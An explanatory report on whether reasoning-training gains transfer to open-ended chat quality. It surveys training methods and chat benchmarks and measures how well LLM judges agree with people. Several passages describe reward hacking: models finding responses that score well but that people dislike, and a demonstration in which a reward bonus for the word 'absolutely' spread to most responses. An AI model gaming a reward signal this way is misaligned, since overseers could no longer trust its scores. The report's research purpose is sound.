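# Whether gains on reasoning carry over to general chat quality after instruction tuning

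## Instruction tuning, reasoning training and the question of transfer

A large language model is a program that generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers first train it to predict the next token in a very large body of text. The resulting base model writes fluently but makes a poor assistant. It may respond to a question with more questions, because many pages that open with a question continue that way. Developers therefore train it further, partly to answer requests and hold a conversation, and partly to solve problems in mathematics, programming and science by writing out long working first. This second kind of training has grown quickly since late 2024. Both kinds adjust the same numerical weights, so training for one purpose can change how the model performs at the other. This report covers one direction of that influence, which is whether a model that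 gets better at problems with checkable answers also gets better at open conversation.

### From base model to assistant

The usual first step is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to reproduce example responses to prompts. When the prompts cover many kinds of request and the responses are what a good assistant would write, the step goes by the name of instruction tuning. Yu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, give the standard loss, the quantity that training pushes down. For a prompt $x$ and an example response made of tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$, it is

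$$L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

averaged over all the examples. Here $\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ is the probability that the model, with weights $\theta$, gives to the next token of the example after the prompt and the tokens before it. A token to which the model already gives probability 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss; a token at 0.01 adds 4.6. Training therefore pulls hardest where the example departs from what the model would have written. The loss also treats the example as the only right continuation, so an equally good response in other words earns nothing.

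SFT can't express that one acceptable response is better than another, but preference training can. The classic recipe comes from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's InstructGPT paper. OpenAI first fine-tuned GPT-3 on responses written by hired labellers. To build a reward model, the researchers removed the final layer of the resulting model and trained it on human judgements to output a single number for any prompt and response. Finally, the fine-tuned model wrote responses, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm called PPO adjusted the fine-tuned model's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely.

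Song (2026), in *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models*, writes the general aim as

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\, r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \right],$$

where $r$ is the reward and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ a frozen reference model, usually the one from which this stage began. The second term is a charge for drifting away from that reference, and $\beta$ sets the price. It is there because a reward model only approximates human taste. Without the charge, training tends to find responses that score well and that people would not in fact like, a failure known as reward hacking. Other algorithms pursue the same aim by different routes. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the separate reward model and works on pairs of responses, raising the probability of the preferred one relative to the other. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO)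 samples several responses to one prompt and reinforces those that beat the group's average.

PPO and GRPO are on-policy, which means the model learns from responses it has just generated, whereas in SFT the examples usually come from a person or another model.

### Verifiable rewards and reasoning traces

For some prompts a reward model is unnecessary, because a program can check the answer. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024), in *Tülu 3*, a fully open recipe for turning base models into assistants, named this approach reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The reward is 1 if the final answer $y$ matches the known answer $y^*$ and 0 if it does not, so that training maximises the share of correct answers:

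$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\, \mathbf{1}\{y = y^*\} \right].$$

For code, the check is whether the program passes a set of tests.

The Chinese company DeepSeek took the method furthest in public, in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It started from a base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, skipped SFT, and had the model write 16 responses to each question. GRPO then gave response $i$ the score $A_i = (r_i - \text{mean})/\text{std}$, where $r_i$ is the response's reward and the mean and standard deviation are taken over all 16 rewards. Counting correctness alone, if four of the 16 responses are right, each of those scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all 16 are right, or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from that question. A second reward, of equal weight, went to responses that put their reasoning between the required markers, but neither reward depended on the content of that reasoning.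 During training, the model began to write hundreds to thousands of tokens before answering, in which it tried approaches, checked them and backtracked.

This written working is called a reasoning trace, and a model that produces one before each response is called a thinking model. Other models can learn to produce traces with less compute through distillation, which needs only SFT. A developer collects questions, has a strong "teacher" model write a trace and an answer to each, often discards the wrong answers, and fine-tunes a "student" model on what remains. In the loss above, the response $y$ becomes the trace followed by the answer. DeepSeek fine-tuned six open models, from 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, on about 800,000 such examples. *OpenThoughts* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2025) used 1.2 million examples for a student with 7 billion parameters. All training of this type is called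 reasoning SFT.

Reasoning traces are long, so they contribute more terms to a loss that has one term per token. General requests such as writing and question answering make up 22 percent of the examples in DeepSeek's collection but, going by the table of counts in *DeepSeek-R1*, roughly 6 percent of the tokens. These examples average about 1,400 tokens, against 6,100 for mathematics and 7,400 for code.

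### What a rule can mark

In one of DeepSeek's training examples, positive numbers $a_1, \dots, a_n$ sum to 17, and $S_n$ is the smallest possible value of $\sum_{k=1}^{n} \sqrt{(2k-1)^2 + a_k^2}$. The task is to find the only $n$ for which $S_n$ is a whole number. The trace treats each square root as the hypotenuse of a right-angled triangle, so that the sum becomes the length of a path, and arrives at $S_n = \sqrt{n^4 + 289}$. It then rechecks the steps because the result looks so simple, factorises 289, reaches $n = 12$, and confirms that $\sqrt{12^4 + 289} = 145$. A program marks a response like this by comparing the number in the final box with 12. It does not check the working, so a correct guess would earn the same reward as a proof.

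Suppose a user asks for a week of cheap dinners, quick to cook on weekdays, for two adults and a child who will not eat fish. A program could count seven dinners and search the text for "salmon", but it could not check whether a child would eat the dishes, whether the Tuesday recipe really takes twenty minutes, whether Thursday's dinner uses Monday's leftovers, or whether the response should have asked about allergies first. There is also no answer key, because thousands of plans would work and two sensible parents might rank the same two plans differently. People, or a model standing in for them, have to score the response. In what follows, chat quality means how good such judges find a response to an open-ended request.

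Both mathematics and conversation include some tasks that a program can check and some that it can't. DeepSeek left proofs out of its reinforcement-learning problems because their correctness is hard to determine automatically, while Lambert and colleagues applied verifiable rewards to precise instructions that a program can check, such as word limits. But most of what makes a conversational response good can't be checked this way. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, having a language model compare a response with a reference answer works for a phrase or a sentence but much less well for long-form writing. Reward models cover the rest, at the risk of reward hacking. To limit that risk, DeepSeek used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in its final stage. Developers thus have a training signal that is reliable and easy to compute for one kind of task, and one that is easier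 to exploit for the other. If gains on the first kind carried over to the second, developers could improve conversation without having to measure its quality during training.

### Transfer, and the model it is measured against

Transfer is a change in one ability caused by training that targeted another. Researchers measure that change against three different baselines, which can lead to opposite conclusions about the same model.

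The most obvious baseline is the checkpoint from which training started. If that checkpoint is a base model, almost any training on questions and answers will appear to improve chat, because the model could barely hold a conversation before. In *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025) report results on a chat benchmark with a scale from −100 to 100. The base version of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B scored −87.6, and Meta's own instruction-tuned version scored −7.0. If a reasoning model trained from that base scored −40, for example, it would be almost 48 points above its starting point but 33 points below Meta's instruction-tuned version.

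A second possible baseline is the developer's own instruction-tuned counterpart to the reasoning model. It is the natural baseline for a user choosing between the two models. DeepSeek-R1 has such a counterpart in DeepSeek-V3, and Olmo3-7B-Think, from the Allen Institute for AI, has one in Olmo3-7B-Instruct. Sometimes the counterpart is also the starting checkpoint, as when Guha and colleagues trained from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which was already a finished assistant. These comparisons are weak because the two models usually differ in many ways besides reasoning. They may also share parts of their training, as when DeepSeek reused some of V3's instruction data for R1. Even with intermediate checkpoints, it is hard to attribute a difference to one training stage. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026), a study of how language models choose between gambles, examined the Olmo pair after each stage and found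 no systematic effect of the later ones. It suggested, only as a hypothesis, that the initial supervised fine-tuning (SFT) caused the difference between the two models.

A matched model removes most of this doubt. Researchers train two models from the same checkpoint, with the same prompts and procedure, but leave the reasoning component out of one. Bhaskar and colleagues had a teacher model write traces and responses, then deleted the traces from the control model's training data. This comparison isolates only the effect of what was removed, so measuring the effect of mathematical data requires a control trained without it. Researchers must then decide whether to replace that data with other text or train the control for less time. Each matched pair also requires at least one additional training run, which helps explain why most of the controlled evidence comes from open models of 1.5 to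 32 billion parameters. It is unclear how far that evidence applies to much larger commercial systems.

### Three questions under one name

"Does reasoning help chat?" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one is often quoted in support of another.

The question of transfer can be about the content of the training data, that is, whether training on mathematics improves chat quality. To test this cleanly, researchers would train two otherwise identical models, one with mathematical problems and one without, and then have them answer ordinary requests, either both with a reasoning trace or both without.

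It can also ask whether writing a trace before answering helps chat. No mathematics need be involved. Bhaskar and colleagues trained models on about 7,500 requests from real users, required a trace $z$ before each response $y$, and let a reward model score the response:

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(y,z)\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\, r(x,y) \right].$$

This approach keeps the reasoning trace from mathematical reasoning training but replaces the automatic check with a preference score. Success would be evidence that planning a response is useful, but it would not show whether training on a thousand olympiad problems helps a model write a meal plan.

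The question may instead be whether a change in training method that helps mathematics also helps chat. Yu and colleagues catalogue many variants of the SFT loss that multiply each token's term by a weight. One gives a token with loss $\ell_i$ a weight proportional to $\exp(-\ell_i/\tau)$, where $\tau$ is the median loss in the batch, so a token at three times the median counts about a seventh as much as one at the median. This is meant to keep a few surprising tokens from pulling the model far from what it already does well. A developer could use this loss on mathematical data in one run and on conversations in another, and find that it helps in both. Because the runs are separate, the method would have carried over without any ability transferring from mathematics to chat.

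A released thinking model often differs from its non-thinking counterpart in three ways: it has been trained on more mathematics, it writes a reasoning trace, and it has gone through a different sequence of training methods. If either model is better at chat, that comparison alone cannot show which of these differences is responsible.

### What developers measure and what users ask

The distinction matters in practice because developers often choose their recipes using task benchmarks, which are tests whose answers a rule can mark. Guha and colleagues ran more than 1,000 experiments to choose questions, filters and teachers. At each step they kept the option with the best average on eight benchmarks in mathematics, code and science, none of which tests conversation. Lambert and colleagues used a broader set that also covered knowledge, safety and instruction following, but its only test of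 open-ended chat was AlpacaEval 2.

Most people use chat assistants for things other than programming and mathematics. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) classified about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to June 2025 and found that roughly 77 percent involved practical guidance, information seeking or writing. Programming accounted for 4.2 percent of messages and mathematical calculation for 3 percent. The same three uses still led in the second quarter of 2026, according to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026). These figures cover only individual accounts, and OpenAI warns in *Signals individual data* that leaving out companies and the coding product Codex probably understates technical use. The mix also varies by product. In its March Economic Index report, Anthropic (2026) assigned 35 percent of Claude.ai conversations to computer and mathematical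 occupations. In its June report, Anthropic (2026) sorted conversations in its chat and Cowork products by what they produced. About a sixth produced code and technical work, a third produced explanations, advice and similar output, and another third produced written documents.

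## How chat quality is scored

No fixed rule can grade an open-ended response such as a meal plan, so researchers measure chat quality by collecting judgements and turning them into a number. The judge may be a person or a language model, known as an LLM judge. Most evaluations show the judge two responses to the same prompt and report a win rate, the share of comparisons that one model wins, or a rating calculated from such wins. Others have the judge grade each response alone. The choice of prompts also matters when testing for transfer, because some well-known chat benchmarks consist largely of programming and mathematics. A model trained on those subjects can score higher on these benchmarks without getting better at ordinary conversation.

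### Blind votes on Arena

Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, is a public website where people compare models without knowing which is which. A visitor types any prompt, and the site picks two models to answer it under the labels A and B. The visitor reads both responses, can continue the chat, and then votes for one of them, for a tie or for "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. The resulting leaderboard is still widely cited as a measure of model quality, according to *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026).

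Chatbot Arena opened in spring 2023. The paper that set out its method, *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), reported about 240,000 votes from 90,000 people by January 2024. Conversations averaged 1.3 turns, so at least 70 percent of them had just one prompt and one pair of responses. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reported that the total had passed 3 million votes by April 2025.

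Arena converts votes into ratings with the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking competitors by their pairwise results. Each model gets a single rating. If one model's rating is $d$ points above another's, the probability that it wins a vote between them is

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}.$$

For a gap of 24 points, $10^{-0.06}$ is about 0.871, so $P = 1/1.871$, or about 53.4 percent. A gap of 100 points gives 64 percent, and a gap of 400 gives 91 percent. A vote between neighbours on the leaderboard is therefore often close to a coin toss. If two models were compared only with each other, it would take about 800 decisive votes to distinguish 53.4 percent from an even split at the 95 percent confidence level.

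The 400 only sets the units. Chiang and colleagues write the formula with $e$ in place of 10 and without the 400, so one unit of strength equals about 174 rating points. A computer then finds the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable. Adding the same amount to every strength changes no prediction, so someone has to choose a reference point. On a similar leaderboard, Scale AI fixed Meta's Llama 4 Maverick at 1,000 and counted a tie as half a win (*SEAL Showdown Technical Report*, 2025). Such ratings show which model people prefer but can't show whether people thought either response was good.

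Arena favours pairs of models whose result is still uncertain, which reduces the number of votes needed, and corrects for the uneven pairing when it calculates the ratings. Since July 2025 it has weighted each vote in inverse proportion to how often that kind of match-up occurs, according to LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog*. A model's rank is one plus the number of models whose confidence intervals lie wholly above its own, so several models can share a rank. LMArena also discards some votes before counting. Removing over-represented prompts cuts about 10 percent of votes, and removing conversations in which the user tried to make a model reveal its identity cuts a little under 4 percent more. A filter added in September 2025 excludes users whose voting looks arbitrary.

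Voters tend to like long and well-formatted responses, so leaderboards often add a correction known as style control. Scale AI writes out its version, in which the probability of a win becomes

$$P = \sigma\big(\beta_1 - \beta_2 + \gamma \cdot \phi\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Here $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ are the strengths of the two models. The list $\phi$ holds the differences between their responses in length, amount of formatting and loading time, and $\gamma$ holds the estimated effect of each difference on votes. The $\beta$ values and $\gamma$ are fitted together, but the ranking uses only the $\beta$ values. They estimate how the models would compare if their responses were equally long, equally formatted and equally quick to load.

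Arena's separate leaderboards are more useful than its overall one for judging transfer. In November 2025, LMArena added eight occupational categories, including "Mathematical" and "Writing, Literature, & Language", and an Expert category that covers the hardest 5.5 percent of prompts. A model whose reasoning gains carried over to conversation should rise in the writing category too.

### MT-Bench

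Human votes are too slow and expensive for a developer who wants to compare twenty checkpoints in a week. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) proposed using GPT-4 in place of the voters and wrote MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions, ten in each of eight categories. In one, the model writes a travel blog post about Hawaii, then rewrites it so that every sentence starts with the letter A.

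In the version most papers report, the judge grades each of the 160 responses from 1 to 10, and the score is the mean. Zheng and colleagues also described a version in which the judge compares two responses, and another, for mathematics problems, in which the judge is given a reference solution. They warned that grading responses one at a time may miss small differences between them, and that the grades may shift when the judge model changes.

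Three of MT-Bench's eight categories are reasoning, mathematics and coding. One mathematics question gives the function $f(x) = 4x^3 - 9x - 14$ and asks for $f(2)$, so a fixed rule could grade the answer. A model that improves only at such problems will raise its MT-Bench score, and a paper that reports this score as a measure of chat quality will appear to show that reasoning gains carry over to chat. Reporting writing and roleplay scores separately would avoid this.

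MT-Bench also has too little room at the top of its scale to separate strong models well. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) compared 20 leading models of April 2024, counting a pair as separated if the 95 percent confidence intervals of their scores did not overlap. MT-Bench separated 22.6 percent of pairs, while the length-controlled form of AlpacaEval 2 separated 83.2 percent. *Infinity Instruct* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2025) reports MT-Bench scores of 7.6 for Mistral-7B-Instruct and 9.0 for an early GPT-4, compared with 16.2 and 50.0 on Arena-Hard.

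MT-Bench can still register gains in small models, but strong models have little room to raise their scores. In *Instruction Quality Matters*, Lee, Lee and Chang (2026) trained a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters on preference data and reported that its score rose from 4.61 to 5.38.

### AlpacaEval and the correction for length

AlpacaEval 2 replaces the grade with a comparison against a fixed baseline. It has 805 prompts, each with a stored response from GPT-4 Turbo. The judge, by default also GPT-4 Turbo, compares the evaluated model's response with the stored one and outputs the probability that the evaluated model's is better. The win rate is the average of these probabilities over all prompts. The baseline compared with itself would score 50 percent.

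A model can easily raise its raw win rate by writing longer responses. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* by testing the opponent, GPT-4 Turbo, against its own normal responses. Its win rate was 22.9 percent when it was told to be concise and 64.3 percent when it was asked for as much detail as possible. The researchers therefore set out to estimate what the win rate would be if both responses had the same length.

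Their method is a logistic regression. Because the opponent never changes, the formula reduces to

$$q = \sigma\!\left(\theta + \varphi \tanh\frac{\Delta}{s} + \psi\,\gamma_x\right),$$

where $q$ is the predicted probability that the judge prefers the evaluated model on prompt $x$. The term $\theta$ is the model's general strength relative to the opponent. $\Delta$ is how much longer its response is than the opponent's, $s$ is the standard deviation of those differences, and $\varphi$ is the effect of length on the judge. The function tanh flattens out, so a response that is ten times too long gains little more than one that is three times too long. Finally, $\gamma_x$ describes how easy the opponent is to beat on this prompt, and $\psi$ how closely the model follows that pattern.

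The researchers first estimated $\gamma_x$ for each prompt from all the models on the leaderboard. They then fitted $\theta$, $\varphi$ and $\psi$ to the judge's verdicts separately for each model. To get the corrected score, they set the length term to zero, recalculated $q$ for every prompt and took the average.

An invented model with $\theta = -0.4$, $\varphi = 0.8$ and $\psi = 1$ is scored on two prompts, with $\gamma_x$ of 0.5 and −0.5. Both of its responses are one standard deviation longer than GPT-4 Turbo's. Since $\tanh(1)$ is about 0.76, length adds 0.61 inside the brackets. The predicted probabilities are 67 and 43 percent, an average of 55, so the model seems to beat GPT-4 Turbo. Without the length term they are 52 and 29 percent, an average of 41, so at equal length the judge would have preferred GPT-4 Turbo overall.

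On the real leaderboard, the correction narrowed GPT-4 Turbo's range between the concise and detailed instructions to 41.9–51.6 percent. A developer could have gamed the correction by cutting short the responses on which a model did badly, so that the regression attributed the losses to length. To prevent this, Dubois and colleagues added a small penalty on large values of $\varphi$, which makes the regression attribute poor results to the model first.

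The method corrects only for length, so headings and bullet points can still sway the judge. It also treats the whole effect of length as unwanted, so a model that writes longer responses to include information the user needs may lose some credit it deserved.

AlpacaEval's prompts are mostly simple requests for information. In *WildBench*, Lin, Deng and colleagues (2024) found that 6 percent were coding tasks and 3 percent were mathematics, while more than 20 prompts asked for recipes. Better coding and mathematics alone can't raise an AlpacaEval score by much, so a gain after reasoning training is more informative about conversation here than on MT-Bench. But a question such as "What is the capital of Australia?" can hardly show which of two capable models is better.

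### Arena-Hard and its second version

Li, Chiang and colleagues built Arena-Hard to address that weakness. They began with 200,000 prompts from Arena, removed duplicates and grouped the rest into about 4,000 topics. GPT-4 Turbo then checked each prompt for seven qualities, including specificity, complexity, problem-solving and technical accuracy. The researchers discarded prompts with fewer than six of these qualities and topics whose prompts averaged fewer than five, then drew two prompts from each of 250 remaining topics.

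The judge, GPT-4 Turbo again, compares each model's responses with those of GPT-4-0314, the March 2023 version. It writes its own solution before reading the two responses, then gives a verdict on a five-point scale, from strongly preferring one to strongly preferring the other. It repeats this with the responses in the opposite order, because LLM judges often favour a response for its position. This produces 1,000 verdicts per model and costs about $20. The score is the model's win rate against GPT-4-0314, calculated with the Bradley-Terry model. Arena-Hard separated 87.4 percent of the pairs in the test where MT-Bench separated 22.6 percent.

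The filter that helps Arena-Hard distinguish between models also makes its prompts less like everyday chat. Topics such as game development and mathematical proofs scored highly, while "Flirty Texting Strategies" was near the bottom. Lin and colleagues found that coding and debugging made up more than 57 percent of the final prompts, far above programming's share of the ChatGPT messages that Chatterji and colleagues classified. A model that has learned to write better code should therefore do well on Arena-Hard even if those gains haven't carried over to conversation.

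Style has a large effect here too. In the November 2024 results in LMArena's *Arena-Hard-Auto*, OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini led with 92.0, ahead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a conventional model, with 85.2. o1-mini's responses averaged about 1,400 tokens, against 690 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Turning on the scoring script's style control option reversed their order, lowering o1-mini to 79.3 and raising Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 86.4.

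A score of 92 also means that the opponent has become too weak. Win rates flatten near the top, so the same gain in percentage points requires a larger improvement there. By the Bradley-Terry formula, going from 50 to 55 percent takes about 35 rating points, and going from 90 to 95 percent takes about 130.

The second version, Arena-Hard v2, has 500 new prompts. Bhaskar and colleagues ran it with GPT-4.1 as the judge and with style control, and noted that a high share of the prompts still involve mathematics and coding. The new opponent is probably OpenAI's o3-mini, because it scores exactly 50 in Wizwand's *Chatbot Evaluation on ArenaHard v2*, a collection of published results. The same page has a column for creative writing, which would be the figure to check for signs of transfer. Scores from the two versions are not comparable. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scores 21.3 on the original without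 style control, and 5.1 on the second version with it.

### WildBench

WildBench has a broader mix of tasks. Lin and colleagues took its 1,024 tasks from WildChat, a collection of a million conversations between real users and chatbots. Three language models rated the difficulty of each candidate task, and the researchers dropped those that all three rated easy. They then sampled from the rest to keep the mix of task types close to that of the original conversations, and people checked the result. Some tasks include up to four earlier turns, which the model has to take into account.

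Each task has its own checklist of five to ten questions, which GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus drafted and people reviewed. For a request to write a poetic essay on the G20 summit, the questions include whether the essay exceeds 1,200 words, whether it contains facts about trade and whether it refers to ancient Indian history, as the user had asked. The judge works through the checklist before giving a verdict. This makes the verdict depend less on general impressions, but a checklist can only cover needs its writers thought of.

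The original paper defined two scores. WB-Score is a grade from 1 to 10 for a single response, rescaled so that a borderline response gets zero. WB-Reward compares two responses and awards +1 for "much better", +0.5 for "slightly better", 0 for a tie, and the matching negative values for worse responses. To limit the advantage of long responses, the researchers added an option that turns a slight win into a tie if the winner is longer by more than a chosen number of characters. They averaged WB-Reward over three opponents of different strength.

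Bhaskar and colleagues report WB-Reward multiplied by 100, on a scale from −100 to 100, with GPT-4 Turbo as the only opponent. A model that the judge finds slightly better on 60 percent of tasks and slightly worse on 40 percent scores $0.6 \times 50 - 0.4 \times 50 = 10$. A model that is much better on 10 percent and equal on the rest also scores 10, so the same score can result from a small, frequent advantage or a large, rare one.

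GPT-4 Turbo is now an easy opponent on WildBench. Bhaskar and colleagues worried that, past a certain point, beating it by a wider margin is weaker evidence of real improvement, so they repeated the test with responses from Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 model, in its place. The same Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct model's score fell from −7.0 to −65.8. A WildBench score therefore means little unless the paper names the opponent.

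### Scores without an opponent

In Creative Writing v3, which Samuel Paech released in 2025, a model writes 96 story chapters under various constraints, and an LLM judge gives an absolute score from 0 to 100. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, Bhaskar and colleagues measured 55.0 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 77.8 for GPT-4o. The base version of the Llama model, which wins only 1.7 percent of AlpacaEval comparisons, still scored 30.2. Stories have no correct answer, so a model can't raise its score by solving more problems correctly. But fiction is only one kind of open-ended request, and the judge's taste in fiction may differ from a reader's.

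Averaging scores from a reward model takes less compute, because the model scores each response without writing out its reasoning or comparing it with another response. *JudgeBench* (2024) also uses these scores to compare pairs of responses, counting the one with the higher score as preferred. Lee and colleagues sampled several responses to each instruction and found that clear instructions raised both the highest and the lowest reward among them.

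A reward model's scores have no fixed unit. Developers usually train the model by applying the Bradley-Terry formula to pairs of responses to the same prompt, so that the probability of preferring $y_1$ to $y_2$ is $\sigma(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))$. Because the formula uses only the difference, adding a constant to all the scores for one prompt would not affect training. Two chat models' mean rewards are therefore comparable when both have answered the same prompts, but a single mean is hard to interpret on its own. Reward models also use different scales. For the one that Bhaskar and colleagues used in most of their training, half a standard deviation was 6.81 points. Lee and colleagues used ArmoRM, for which a score of 0.13 was enough to put a response in roughly the top 30 percent.

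Mean reward is least trustworthy when it comes from the same reward model used in training, because training is designed to raise that score. Bhaskar and colleagues demonstrated the problem by adding a bonus for the word "absolutely". After 100 training steps, about 95 percent of responses contained the word, which would have counted as an improvement in mean reward.

### IFEval and IFBench

Papers often list IFEval alongside these benchmarks to measure how well a model follows instructions. It has 541 prompts with constraints that a program can check, such as a ban on commas. IFBench, from 2025, has 294 prompts with less familiar constraints, such as including three numbers in the 22nd sentence. Both tests score how often the model complied, on a scale from 0 to 100. IFBench is much harder. Bhaskar and colleagues report that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scores 75.6 on IFEval and 23.8 on IFBench.

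IFEval checks whether a response obeys instructions such as a ban on commas, without a judge rating its quality, so a page of nonsense can pass and a helpful letter can fail over one comma. *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (Chatterjee, Renduchintala et al., 2025) accordingly treats IFEval as an objective test of instruction following and uses AlpacaEval and MT-Bench for conversation.

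Scores for chat quality and constraint-following can move in opposite directions. In one of their control runs, Bhaskar and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on example responses and then against a reward model, without reasoning traces. Its WildBench score rose from −7.0 to 42.0, while its IFEval score fell from 75.6 to 61.2. They attribute the fall to the reward model, which is poor at detecting whether a response follows constraints such as a rule about commas. This report treats IFEval and IFBench as task benchmarks. A gain on them after reasoning training is evidence that the model follows constraints better, which users value, but it doesn't show whether people would prefer the responses.

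### Comparing scores, and what remains in use

Chat scores are comparable within a paper but often not between papers, even when the benchmark has the same name, because the opponent model or the judge may differ. Chatterjee and colleagues used the first version of AlpacaEval, in which the opponent is text-davinci-003, a much older OpenAI model, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. They used Llama-3.3-70B as the judge for MT-Bench. Bhaskar and colleagues used AlpacaEval 2 but replaced its judge with GPT-4o.

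Designers of automatic benchmarks usually defend them by their correlation with Arena. Dubois and colleagues reported 0.98 for length-controlled AlpacaEval. Lin and colleagues reported 0.98 for WB-Reward and only 0.89 for AlpacaEval, and Li, Chiang and colleagues placed Arena-Hard ahead of AlpacaEval. The papers used different sets of models and different kinds of correlation, and in each the new method had the highest correlation. The correlations were also calculated across models of very unequal strength. A controlled study of transfer has to distinguish two checkpoints from one training run, and a benchmark that ranks unequal models correctly may still fail to do that.

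Some chat benchmarks have aged better than others. Arena continually adds new prompts and models, so it can't become too easy in the way a fixed set of prompts does. Arena-Hard v2 has replaced the original Arena-Hard. MT-Bench is saturated for strong models, and AlpacaEval 2 still compares models against one from 2023, yet Lee and colleagues reported scores on both in 2026 for models with 7 and 8 billion parameters.

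| Instrument | Judge | What it rewards | What it misses | Standing in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena | Visitors, voting blind | Responses people prefer to their own prompts | Whether either response was good; long conversations | In use |
| MT-Bench | LLM, grades 1–10 | Sound responses over two turns, including mathematics and code | Differences between strong models | Saturated, still reported for small models |
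| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | LLM, against GPT-4 Turbo | Preferred responses to mostly simple requests | Hard tasks; formatting effects; the value of useful detail | In use, with an old opponent |
| Arena-Hard | LLM, against a fixed opponent | Solutions to demanding, often technical prompts | Casual and personal requests | First version superseded by v2 |
| WildBench | LLM with a checklist for each task | Meeting the stated needs of real users | Needs that the checklist omits | Usable with a newer opponent |
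| Creative Writing v3 | LLM, grades 0–100 | Fiction that suits the judge | Every other kind of request | Newer than most; tests fiction only |
| Mean reward | Reward model | Features that its training data favoured | Reward hacking; any absolute standard | In use, mainly during training |
| IFEval, IFBench | Program | Obeying constraints that a rule can check | Whether the response is any good | IFBench is the harder successor |

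## Tests of whether chat scores measure quality

A chat score can show transfer only if it rises when responses improve and stays the same when they don't. Researchers have tested this by comparing how LLM judges and people evaluate responses, and by altering responses in known ways to see how the score changes.

### Agreement between judges and people

In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) had 21 language models judge 2,391 pairs of MT-Bench responses that human experts had already judged. When the experts had picked a winner, the models agreed with them 79 to 85 percent of the time. *MindTailor* (2026) uses 2023 MT-Bench figures as its reference for agreement between two people, which is about 63 percent including ties and 81 percent excluding them. By the measure that excludes ties, a good LLM judge is as reliable as a second person.

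But some agreement happens by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 0 means no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The 21 judges scored between 0.38 and 0.51. Norman and colleagues put the gap between these values and the raw percentages down to chance, which explains only part of it. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best judge by kappa, agreed with the experts 84.9 percent of the time. With three possible verdicts and chance agreement of one third, that would give a kappa of 0.77, not 0.51. The raw percentages leave out the pairs that experts called ties, while kappa seems to include them. Much of the shortfall therefore probably comes from judges naming a winner where people saw none.

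Human raters also disagree with each other, and how much depends on who they are. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, analysed 10,461 comparisons that two crowdworkers and two screened experts had each rated on a five-point scale. The two experts disagreed on 50.1 percent of them. In the 2,885 comparisons where the experts agreed with each other and the crowdworkers did too, the two groups still picked opposite winners 9.2 percent of the time. All three LLM judges in the study matched the crowdworkers more often than they matched the experts, by 4 to 7 percentage points.

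Other figures for human agreement vary widely. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports agreement of 0.27 for one preference dataset and 0.39 for another, measured by weighted kappa, which counts large disagreements more heavily. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) reports more than 0.8 for a newer dataset. Filtering may explain some of the difference, since Zhang and colleagues restored high-disagreement samples that the published version of one dataset had left out. Agreement also depends on the task. In *Judge's Verdict* (2025), where people checked answers against a reference, the average kappa between them was 0.80.

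Zhang and colleagues examined disagreements by hand and found that most came from taste or vague prompts and comparatively few from mistakes. The preferred amount of detail was a factor in about 40 percent of cases, formatting in 20 to 32 percent, and errors in the responses in 14 to 24 percent. Many requests may therefore have no single ranking for a judge to recover.

Newer models agree with each other more than with people. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), which compared research ideas, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol each agreed with the human annotators about 64 percent of the time and with each other 82 percent of the time. Two people agreed only 44 percent of the time. *TaP* (2025) also found more agreement between models (above 90 percent) than between people (near 80 percent) on 300 pairs of responses to general prompts. A second LLM judge is therefore a weak check on the first,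 because the two may share the same preferences.

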